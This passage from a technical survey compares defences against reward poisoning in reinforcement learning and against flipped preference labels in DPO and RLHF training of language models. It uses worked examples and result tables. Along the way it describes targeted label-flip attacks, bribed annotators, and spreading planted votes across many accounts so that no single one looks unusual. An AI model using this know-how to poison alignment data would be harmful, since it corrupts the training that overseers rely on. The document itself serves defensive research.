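With 20 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the square root is about 774, or 0.08 per round, for scores between 0 and 1. After a million rounds it would be 0.008 per round. Nika and colleagues prove that if the sequence of true rewards is itself adversarial, no defender can improve on √T growth, even one that sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

A defender who knows that each round's true rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution can do better. The regret of a second algorithm grows only as log T against an attacker with a fixed margin, and roughly as T^(1/4) or T^(1/3) against two types of attacker that learn.

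An agent with low regret may still lose a lot of reward to the attack, because even the best candidate may do so. However, Nika and colleagues also show that simpler defenders can do worse. In some games, the regret of a defender that ignores the poisoned rewards and relies only on past true ones grows in proportion to T. The same is true of a defender that doesn't know the attack method, if the attacker can switch between two.

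In a 10,000-round test on the navigation task, which has 512 deterministic policies, regret grew linearly for an agent without a defence and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. An agent that used the same learning method as Exp3-DARP to choose directly among the 512 policies improved only late in the run. Exp3-DARP, which chose among only 20 margins, improved much sooner. The method requires a true score that the attacker can't falsify.

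### Limiting the amount of corruption

Other defences assume that the attacker can make any kind of change but can corrupt only a limited amount of the data. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns over T episodes without knowing how many of them, C, are corrupt. In a corrupt episode, both the rewards and the transitions may be false.

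Efficient learners are vulnerable because they soon stop trying actions that look bad, so a few false rewards early on can make them avoid a good action for a long time. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side, each of which learns from a smaller random sample of episodes than the one before. If 1,000 episodes are corrupt, a learner that uses one episode in 1,000 will use only about one of them. Learners with smaller samples are slower but less exposed to corruption, so they can correct the faster ones. The method has near-optimal regret when nothing is corrupt, and its guarantee weakens gradually as C grows.

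In that guarantee, the main term grows as C × √T. With a million episodes and 1,000 corrupt ones, this is a billion divided by a thousand, or one million, which is no better than losing a full point in every episode. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the effect of corruption to √T instead of multiplying by it, but its exploration method is computationally inefficient. In 2022, Wei, Dann and Zimmert proved a bound of the form

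Regret ≤ constant × (√T + C),

apart from logarithmic factors, again without knowledge of C. In the same example, √T + C is only 2,000.

No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. An attacker who corrupts the first C episodes can make every action earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from those episodes and loses a fixed amount in each on average.

These bounds are consistent with the earlier result that an online attacker can defeat any efficient learner with reward changes whose total grows only as √T, because the two results count corruption differently. The online attacker sees the agent's action first, and only changes to rewards that the agent receives count towards the total. In the bounds above, the attacker must choose the false environment before the agent acts, and the episode counts as corrupt even if the agent never takes a penalised action. A standing penalty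 on non-target actions therefore corrupts every episode, which makes C equal to T and the bound too weak to be useful.

Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun considered a stronger attacker in their 2021 paper *Robust Policy Gradient Against Strong Data Corruption*. This attacker can respond to the agent's actions within an episode and corrupt up to a share ε of all episodes. They prove three results, in which the loss is the gap between the learned policy and the best one:

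- No algorithm can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than in proportion to ε.
- Natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, has a loss of order √ε if the false rewards are bounded.
- A version that filters out suspicious data has a loss of order ε^(1/4), even if the false rewards are unbounded.

With 1% of episodes corrupt, these quantities are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.32, before multiplying by constants. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose two actions each give a reward of either 0 or 1, and one of them gives 1 slightly more often. An attacker who can alter 1% of the episodes can erase a difference of one percentage point, and possibly a larger one, so the agent cannot tell which action is better.

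### Why data coverage matters offline

An attacker who edits a stored dataset can concentrate on the records that matter most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an action appears in a share p of the records, altering a share ε of all records can shift that action's average reward by up to

ε / p.

Suppose 100 actions each account for 1% of the records. One truly earns 0.6 on average and the rest earn 0.5. The attacker can lower the best action's average to 0.5 by altering 0.1% of the records. All 100 actions then look the same, so no algorithm can identify the best one.

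In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from 2022, Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun prove the general version of this result. In a linear Markov decision process with d features, the worst-case loss is

at least a constant × d × ε,

even if the attacker changes only rewards. They also give algorithms that come close to this limit, by replacing ordinary least squares with a regression method that tolerates corrupt records.

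If the data cover some actions poorly, the learner also needs the value of ε, the fraction of records that may be corrupted. Suppose action A accounts for 1% of the records and appears to earn 1.0, while action B accounts for 99% and appears to earn 0.5. If ε is 0, the learner should pick A. If ε is 1%, every record of A may be false and A's true reward may be 0, so a cautious learner should pick B. The data are identical in both cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that no offline learner can adapt to an unknown ε when coverage is poor. An online learner can try A again to collect more evidence.

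### Certificates for individual decisions

The bounds so far describe an algorithm's worst case. A developer may instead want to know whether poisoning could have changed a particular decision by a particular trained system. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides certificates for such decisions in offline learning. The developer divides the recorded trajectories into groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action.

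Suppose that in some state, 30 of 50 policies vote to brake and 20 vote to accelerate. Adding or deleting one trajectory changes the training data of only one policy, so it can change at most one vote. After four such changes, braking still wins by at least 26 to 24. The decision to brake is therefore certified against any four additions or deletions, whatever the trajectories contain. The developer can compute this bound without knowing anything about the attacker.

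A certificate for total reward is harder to compute. One changed action can take the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited, where the poisoning may change further votes, so the calculation has to cover every route that could result. Certificates also show only that a decision is stable, so if all 50 policies are bad, their unanimous vote will still have a strong certificate. Using more groups limits the effect of each trajectory but leaves each policy with less data to learn from.

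### Training a learner against simulated attackers

Researchers can train a neural network to behave like a robust algorithm instead of designing one by hand. An *in-context* reinforcement learner is a network trained on many tasks. It adapts to a new task using a record of its recent actions and rewards, without any change to its parameters. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training by falsifying the rewards in that record.

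In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) build AT-DPT from an existing learner of this type, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). They train the DPT on 200 tasks at once, with a separate simulated attacker for each. The attackers learn to reduce the DPT's true reward, while the DPT learns to predict the best action from the falsified record.

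In the main test, each task had five actions with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner made 500 choices. Each reward had a 40% chance of being falsified. The table shows total regret, where lower is better. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. The third column shows results against an attacker trained specifically against the learner in that row.

| Learner | No attack | Trained attacker | Random attack |
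|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard algorithms for this kind of problem, and their robust versions come from earlier theoretical work. AT-DPT did far better than any of them against trained attackers, but it had the highest regret against random changes, so the training did not make it more robust in general.

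The result also depends on the type of attacker used in training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues tested AT-DPT against attackers that adapted to its past actions, its regret rose to 88.1, about as high as that of the standard algorithms. Training against such attackers lowered that regret to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

In a small grid world with two goals, AT-DPT collected an average reward of 242 against its own trained attacker, compared with 144 for DPT. Without an attack, AT-DPT collected 267 and DPT 307. Natural policy gradient, after 100 episodes of practice in the same grid, collected 229 against its own attacker and 242 without one. This small drop is consistent with the robustness that Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun had proved for the method.

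Nobody has proved that AT-DPT's training against simulated attackers converges to a robust learner. The training also needs someone to supply the best action for each task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these actions with the second-best action, regret against the trained attacker rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### What each defence must know in advance

| Defence | What it requires | Support |
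|---|---|---|
| Banihashem and colleagues | Exact transitions, the attacker's cost norm and an upper limit on the margin | Proof and small experiments |
| Nika and colleagues | The attack method, a list of candidate margins and a true score after every round | Proof and small experiments |
| Lykouris and colleagues | An attacker who commits before the agent acts; the amount of corruption can be unknown | Proof |
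| Natural policy gradient | A limit on the size of false rewards | Proof |
| Robust offline learning | The corrupt share ε, if coverage is poor | Proof |
| COPA | Data that the developer can divide by trajectory | A certificate for each decision |
| AT-DPT | Practice tasks with known best actions, and simulated attackers that resemble the real ones | Experiments |

The attacker chooses the margin and the cost norm, so a developer can only guess at them. The developer has more control over the share of data that is corrupt. If a developer buys equal amounts of data from 50 suppliers, one dishonest supplier can corrupt at most 2% of it. But a known limit may still be too high to help. If the data cover 100 actions equally, corrupting 2% is enough to replace every record of any two actions.

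## Defences for learners trained on corrupted preferences

Honest annotators disagree so often that a surprising label is not evidence of an attack. A defence for preference data therefore has to assume something about how the wrong labels arose, and the easiest case is that they are random.

### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is independently reversed with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Their theory requires the developer to know ε. In practice, they choose ε by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

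Write T for a comparison's DPO loss under the true label and R for its loss under the opposite label. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, so the loss under the recorded label averages (1 − ε)T + εR. If the developer reverses the recorded label, the loss averages (1 − ε)R + εT. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, cancels R and leaves (1 − 2ε)T. The corrected loss is therefore

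[(1 − ε) × loss under the recorded label − ε × loss under the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε),

and its average is exactly T.

Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons favour a rival drink over a cola by 700 to 300. Random flips at a rate of 30% shrink this lead to about 580 to 420. With ε = 0.3, the corrected loss counts each recorded label 1.75 times and subtracts 0.75 of a label for the opposite answer. The rival's total becomes 1.75 × 580 − 0.75 × 420 = 700, and the cola's becomes 300, as before the flips.

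An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division. In the example, it would turn a split of 580 to 420 into 532 to 468, even closer to a tie. It makes the policy more cautious but does not recover the honest preference.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

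√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where n is the number of comparisons. The answers in the data must also cover the features well. At a flip rate of 30%, the bound is 2.5 times as large as with clean labels, so the developer needs 6.25 times as many comparisons to make up for the noise. In tests on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF with added random flips, the corrected loss beat both ordinary and conservative DPO.

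### Why the correction backfires against chosen flips

The correction works only if the flips are spread evenly. If an attacker reverses 400 of the 700 votes for the rival and leaves votes on other products alone, the cola leads 700 to 300. With ε still at 0.3, the correction changes these totals to 1,000 and 0, making the false majority unanimous. If the attacker reverses 500 votes instead, the corrected totals are 1,250 and −250. The loss then has no minimum, because the developer can always lower it further by making the policy favour the cola more strongly.

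The gradients show the same problem. Ordinary DPO almost stops adjusting the policy for a comparison once the policy strongly agrees with the label. With ε = 0.3, the corrected loss always gives each comparison a gradient weight of at least 0.75 times ordinary DPO's maximum, so planted labels keep affecting the policy after it has learned them.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a dataset derived from Reddit. They then calculated the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained with DPO on the clean labels, where 0 means the two policies are identical. The corrected loss cut the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 when the flips were random, but raised it from 0.289 to 1.079 when an attacker chose the flips to reach a target policy.

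Dr.DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), doesn't need a flip rate. It gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, assuming that they are more likely to be wrong. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, the weight is proportional to the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded label, so a label given 90% counts nine times as much as one given 10%. But a policy that has begun to learn planted labels gives low probabilities to the honest labels that contradict them, so the method can discount the honest labels instead. In the targeted attack its divergence was 1.066, almost as high as that of the corrected loss.

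Even for random flips, the best method varies across tests on language models. The corrected loss ranked first on LLaMA-3.2-1B in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026). *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. The corrected loss and conservative DPO slowed the decline in performance there, but both still did noticeably worse at higher flip rates. Dr.DPO was the strongest existing method, and the paper's new method did better still. The new method weakens the parts of each update that conflict with the policy's current ranking and limits the influence of extreme comparisons.

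### Trimming an arbitrary share of the data

A developer may prefer to assume only that the amount of corruption is limited. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker inspect the dataset and then change up to a share ε of its records in any way. Each record is a comparison between two sequences of actions, and the attacker may alter the sequences as well as the label. The paper assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features and that the learner knows ε.

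The method first estimates the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward weights and the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood, and ignores the rest. Finding the best subset exactly is hard in general, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between keeping the comparisons that the current weights explain best and refitting the weights to them. They stop when the fit improves by no more than ε². Because the attacker may also have altered features, they rescale the features beforehand, using a robust estimate of how they vary, and filter out suspicious records.

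Trimming can't restore the honest labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators would favour the rival drink by 700 to 300, and an attacker reverses 100 votes to make it 600 to 400. Trimming 10% removes 100 votes from the smaller side, leaving 600 to 300. This gives the rival a 67% share, closer to the honest 70% than to the poisoned 60%. But if the honest vote was 530 to 470, the same attack gives the cola a lead of 570 to 430, and trimming widens it to 570 to 330. Trimming limits how far the estimate can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner ranks each pair correctly.

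The second stage is pessimistic planning. The learner builds a set of reward functions compatible with its estimate, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. If answer A has an estimated reward of 0.8 ± 0.1 and answer B has 1.0 ± 0.5, the learner chooses A, because A's reward is at least 0.7 while B's could be as low as 0.5. To find this policy, Mandal and colleagues use algorithms that resist corrupted data when rewards are numerical.

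The amount of reward the learner can lose depends on what the data cover. Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary along every combination of features, and the learner can plan with its single estimate instead of the set. The other two conditions are weaker and mainly concern the features that matter for the policy the learner has to match. The table leaves out constants and the effects of the number of features and steps.

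| Coverage condition | How the loss grows with ε | Value at ε = 1% | Calls to the planning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε × exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.09 | 1 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | Proportional to 1/ε³ |

The method in the last row needs so many calls because its planning algorithm returns only a policy and an estimate of that policy's value, so the learner must try many slightly different reward functions to find out which direction makes things worse. The number of calls is also proportional to d⁵, so with 10 features and 1% corruption it is around 10¹¹. For the method in the middle row, Mandal and colleagues designed a planning algorithm that returns the direction as well.

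The omitted factors matter too. In the middle row, the bound on the loss for a single-step problem is proportional to d^1.5. With 100 features and 1% corruption, the bound is about 100 if the other factors are 1. Rewards in this model lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20 anyway. The theorem shows how the loss shrinks as corruption falls, but it gives little assurance about a dataset of realistic complexity.

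### Removing the comparisons where a flip matters most

Yang and colleagues designed their defence for an attacker who flips at most K labels, chosen to reach a target policy. They describe it as the first version of DPO built to resist such attacks. Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). The feature vector ψ(x, y) is fixed and has norm at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights θ.

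For each comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the difference between their DPO rewards. The comparison contributes −β(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient. Reversing the label changes this contribution to βσ(z)v. The difference is βv, whatever the current weights are, so each flip pushes in the same direction throughout training.

The size of that push, β times the length of v, is the comparison's *impact score*. Reversing a label changes the sign of v but not its length, so a defender can calculate every score from the poisoned data. The score measures how much flipping the label would matter, not whether anyone has flipped it.

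Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked r among the top K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring comparison had a weight of 0.09 and the one ranked 24,000th about 0.30.

The guarantee compares training on the poisoned, trimmed data with ordinary DPO on all the clean data. For any attack of at most K flips among N comparisons, the two gradients differ by at most

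(bias from trimming) + K × δ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest score that remains. The second term covers flips that survive the trimming. The first covers the honest information lost with the removed comparisons, and it is at most (K × δ + the sum of the K highest scores)/N.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and the attacker may flip 100 labels. Without a defence, the attack can change the average gradient by at most 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.2. Trimming the 100 high-scoring comparisons lowers this maximum to 100 × 0.5/900, or about 0.06, but may add a bias as high as 0.25. The total of 0.31 is worse than the 0.2 without a defence. The bound that a defender can compute from the scores is always worse with trimming, because the allowance for bias alone exceeds the most that the attacker could do to undefended DPO. Trimming helps only if the removed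 comparisons resemble the others closely enough for the actual bias to be small, and the defender would need clean labels to check that. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank defences.

The gradient bound also gives a bound on the final policy if the weights θ stay within a fixed distance of their starting point and the remaining comparisons vary along every direction in which training moves the weights. The loss then has a minimum curvature μ. If the gradient bound is Δ, the poisoned and clean weights differ by at most Δ/μ, however long training lasts, and the KL divergence between the policies is at most ½(Δ/μ)². Both bounds hold for gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at each step, if K is at least the true number of flips.

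Since μ can be tiny, Yang and colleagues also tried a penalty of (λ/2) × (distance from the starting weights)². The penalty adds λ to the curvature, but it can increase Δ by as much as λ times the largest allowed distance, because it pulls the policy toward its starting weights even when the labels are uncorrupted.

### Results with 48,000 flipped labels

In the SHP experiment, a small frozen language model turned each answer into 384 features, and training adjusted 384 weights. Yang and colleagues used three attacks that each flipped 48,000 labels. The first chose labels at random, and the second chose those with the highest impact scores. The third came from the same researchers' earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Its target is the clean solution reflected through the starting weights. It picks flips one at a time so that together they cancel the gradient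 at the target, which makes training settle nearby.

The table shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels. WDPO is an earlier distributionally robust method that penalises sensitivity to small changes in the answers' features.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
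| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against the attack that flips labels on the highest-scoring comparisons, because that attack ranks comparisons exactly as the defence does and trimming removed every flipped label. Against the targeted attack, trimming alone was worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped labels were among the 48,000 highest-scoring comparisons, and the defence removed many honest comparisons along with them.

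The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack. By itself it cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it only to 0.118. WDPO's divergence under attack was slightly lower still, but it was already 0.096 without an attack, so nearly all of it comes from using the method.

The zeros in the first column depend on the defender knowing that nobody has attacked. When the data was clean but the defender expected 48,000 flips, Trim-K produced a divergence of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K produced one of 0.007.

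Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, using a different divergence measure based on two answers per prompt. On every dataset, both trimming methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but did worse than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 5%. At that level, the divergence on UltraFeedback was 0.010 for DPO and 0.024 for Trim-K with the penalty. Even at 30%, adding trimming to the penalty lowered the divergence on HH-RLHF only from 0.072 to 0.071.

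The proof does not extend to neural networks, because the effect of a flipped label changes as the network learns. In a preliminary test with a very small network, flipping 30% of the labels gave a divergence from the clean policy of 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with the penalty and trimming. Recalculating the scores during training lowered the last figure to 0.106. Nobody has yet reported this defence protecting a full language model, and divergence from the clean policy does not directly measure answer quality.

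### Training against nearby preference distributions

Distributionally robust training aims to limit the harm from corrupted preferences without singling out particular labels. The developer chooses a radius around the observed data and trains the policy to minimise its highest loss on any distribution within that radius. If the honest distribution lies within the radius, the policy's loss on honest data cannot exceed this worst case.

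DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applies this idea only to the labels. It starts with an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer, and lets the true probability p be any value for which

(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q).

The worst case shifts q by √(ρq(1 − q)) against the policy's current ranking. Training against this shift adds almost no computation and penalises a policy that is confident where people are divided.

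When many people have judged the same pair, the radius ρ determines how many flipped votes DPO-PRO covers. Suppose 100 annotators split 60 to 40 and ρ is 0.01. The allowed shift is about 0.049, which covers four flipped votes. If they split 95 to 5, it covers two. It covers none if they are unanimous or if the dataset contains only one label for the pair. In those cases, DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels, for example by treating 1 as 0.95.

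Jian and Yang's method, TPO, can work with single labels. Its radius is the share of each label's weight that may have switched sides. If m is the DPO reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the worst-case loss is

−log σ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0).

Ordinary DPO keeps lowering its loss by increasing m, but TPO's loss has its minimum at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05, that minimum is at m ≈ 2.94, which corresponds to 95% of people preferring the recorded winner. For positive m, the formula is the same as conservative DPO's. TPO also protects against changes in the prompts and in the mix of user groups, with a separate radius for each.

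TPO's radius ρ applies to each label separately, so a radius of 1% allows a 1% change in every label but not the complete reversal of any label. An attacker who reverses 100 of 10,000 labels changes only 1% of the dataset, but the attack still falls outside that radius. To cover complete reversals, the developer would have to set ρ to 1, but at any value from one half upwards the best m is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore limits how strongly a planted label can affect the policy, but it does not guarantee that the policy ranks the two answers correctly.

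Jian and Yang prove that, for log-linear policies, the trained weights approach those that minimise the worst-case loss, at a rate of n^(−1/4) for the smallest user group. Halving that error bound takes about 16 times as much data. The theorem covers error from limited data and doesn't guarantee protection against poisoning.

In poisoning experiments on LLaMA-3.2-1B, every method's accuracy on clean comparisons fell as the share of flipped training labels rose. With random flips, TPO generally beat ordinary DPO but not the noise-corrected loss. A second attack flipped the comparisons in which a reward model scored the two answers furthest apart. Dr.DPO did well when there were few of these flips, and TPO did best when there were many. This attack makes the labels as wrong as possible but has no target policy, so these results don't show how TPO would fare against the attack that defeated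 Dr.DPO on SHP.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback and on a public health task. For UltraFeedback, they took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed each with the probability of the opposite preference, so that a 90% preference with 20% noise became 74%. They report that DPO-PRO withstood noisy preferences better than ordinary DPO and earlier robust variants. This noise weakens all preferences in the same way, whereas an attacker would concentrate on a few.

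### Limiting what one annotator can do

None of these methods uses information about who supplied each label, although a company that employs annotators usually has it. The following way to use it for reward models is deduced from COPA's split-and-vote method, described in the previous section. The company divides its annotators into 50 groups and trains a separate reward model on the labels from each. If 35 models score an honest answer above one that praises the cola, and 15 do the opposite, the majority's ranking is certified against any nine dishonest annotators, however many labels they flip.

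That certificate covers the ranking of two given answers, but not a policy that has searched through many answers for one that the reward models overrate. It also requires that labels in one group don't influence the data in another. This requirement fails if the company retrains the chatbot as labels arrive and asks annotators to compare its latest answers, because an attacker's early labels then affect what everyone else sees. Yang and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) as work on both attacks and defences for this online setting.

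Collecting several votes for each pair also reduces each annotator's influence. Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer the same answer. A dishonest annotator who provides the only label always decides the outcome. If two honest annotators also vote, she decides it only when they disagree, which happens 42% of the time. With four honest voters, she decides it only when they split evenly, which happens 26% of the time. The votes also supply the probabilities that DPO-PRO needs, but the company has to pay for three or five times as many labels.

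Relabelling a random sample is cheaper but unlikely to expose a small attack. Suppose a second annotator would contradict 30% of honest labels, and so 70% of flipped ones. If an attacker has flipped 0.5% of the labels, the contradiction rate rises from 30% to 30.2%. Even if the company knew the normal rate exactly, it would need to relabel about 210,000 comparisons for that increase to be twice the standard error. For an attack on 5% of the labels, 2,100 would be enough. Relabelling can still improve the data for other reasons, as the *RLTHF* experiment on HH-RLHF suggests.

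Comparing annotators works much better if the company knows what to look for. Suppose the bribed annotator labels 1,000 comparisons, 50 of which involve the cola, and honest people prefer the cola 30% of the time. An honest annotator would choose it about 15 times, and more than 25 would be very unusual, but she chooses it all 50 times. The company would catch her if it checked the cola comparisons separately, but might miss her if it checked only her overall agreement with colleagues, because her other 950 labels are honest. If the drinks maker instead uses 50 accounts that each favour the cola once, no single account looks unusual.

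### The defences compared

| Defence | Assumed corruption | What the developer must know | Guarantee | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | Independent random flips | The flip rate | Limited loss of reward for log-linear policies | 160,000 SHP comparisons with 384 weights |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any change to a share ε of records | ε and the type of coverage | Limited loss of reward in linear environments | Theory only |
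| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Up to K chosen flips | An upper limit on K | Limited distance from the clean policy, for log-linear policies | 160,000 SHP comparisons with 384 weights |
| DPO-PRO | A limited shift in each preference probability | A radius, and several votes or a score for each pair | Exact worst-case loss within the radius | UltraFeedback, about 60,000 comparisons |
| TPO | Limited shifts in labels, prompts and user groups | A radius for each kind of shift | Convergence to the robust optimum for log-linear policies | Poisoning test on a model with 1 billion parameters |
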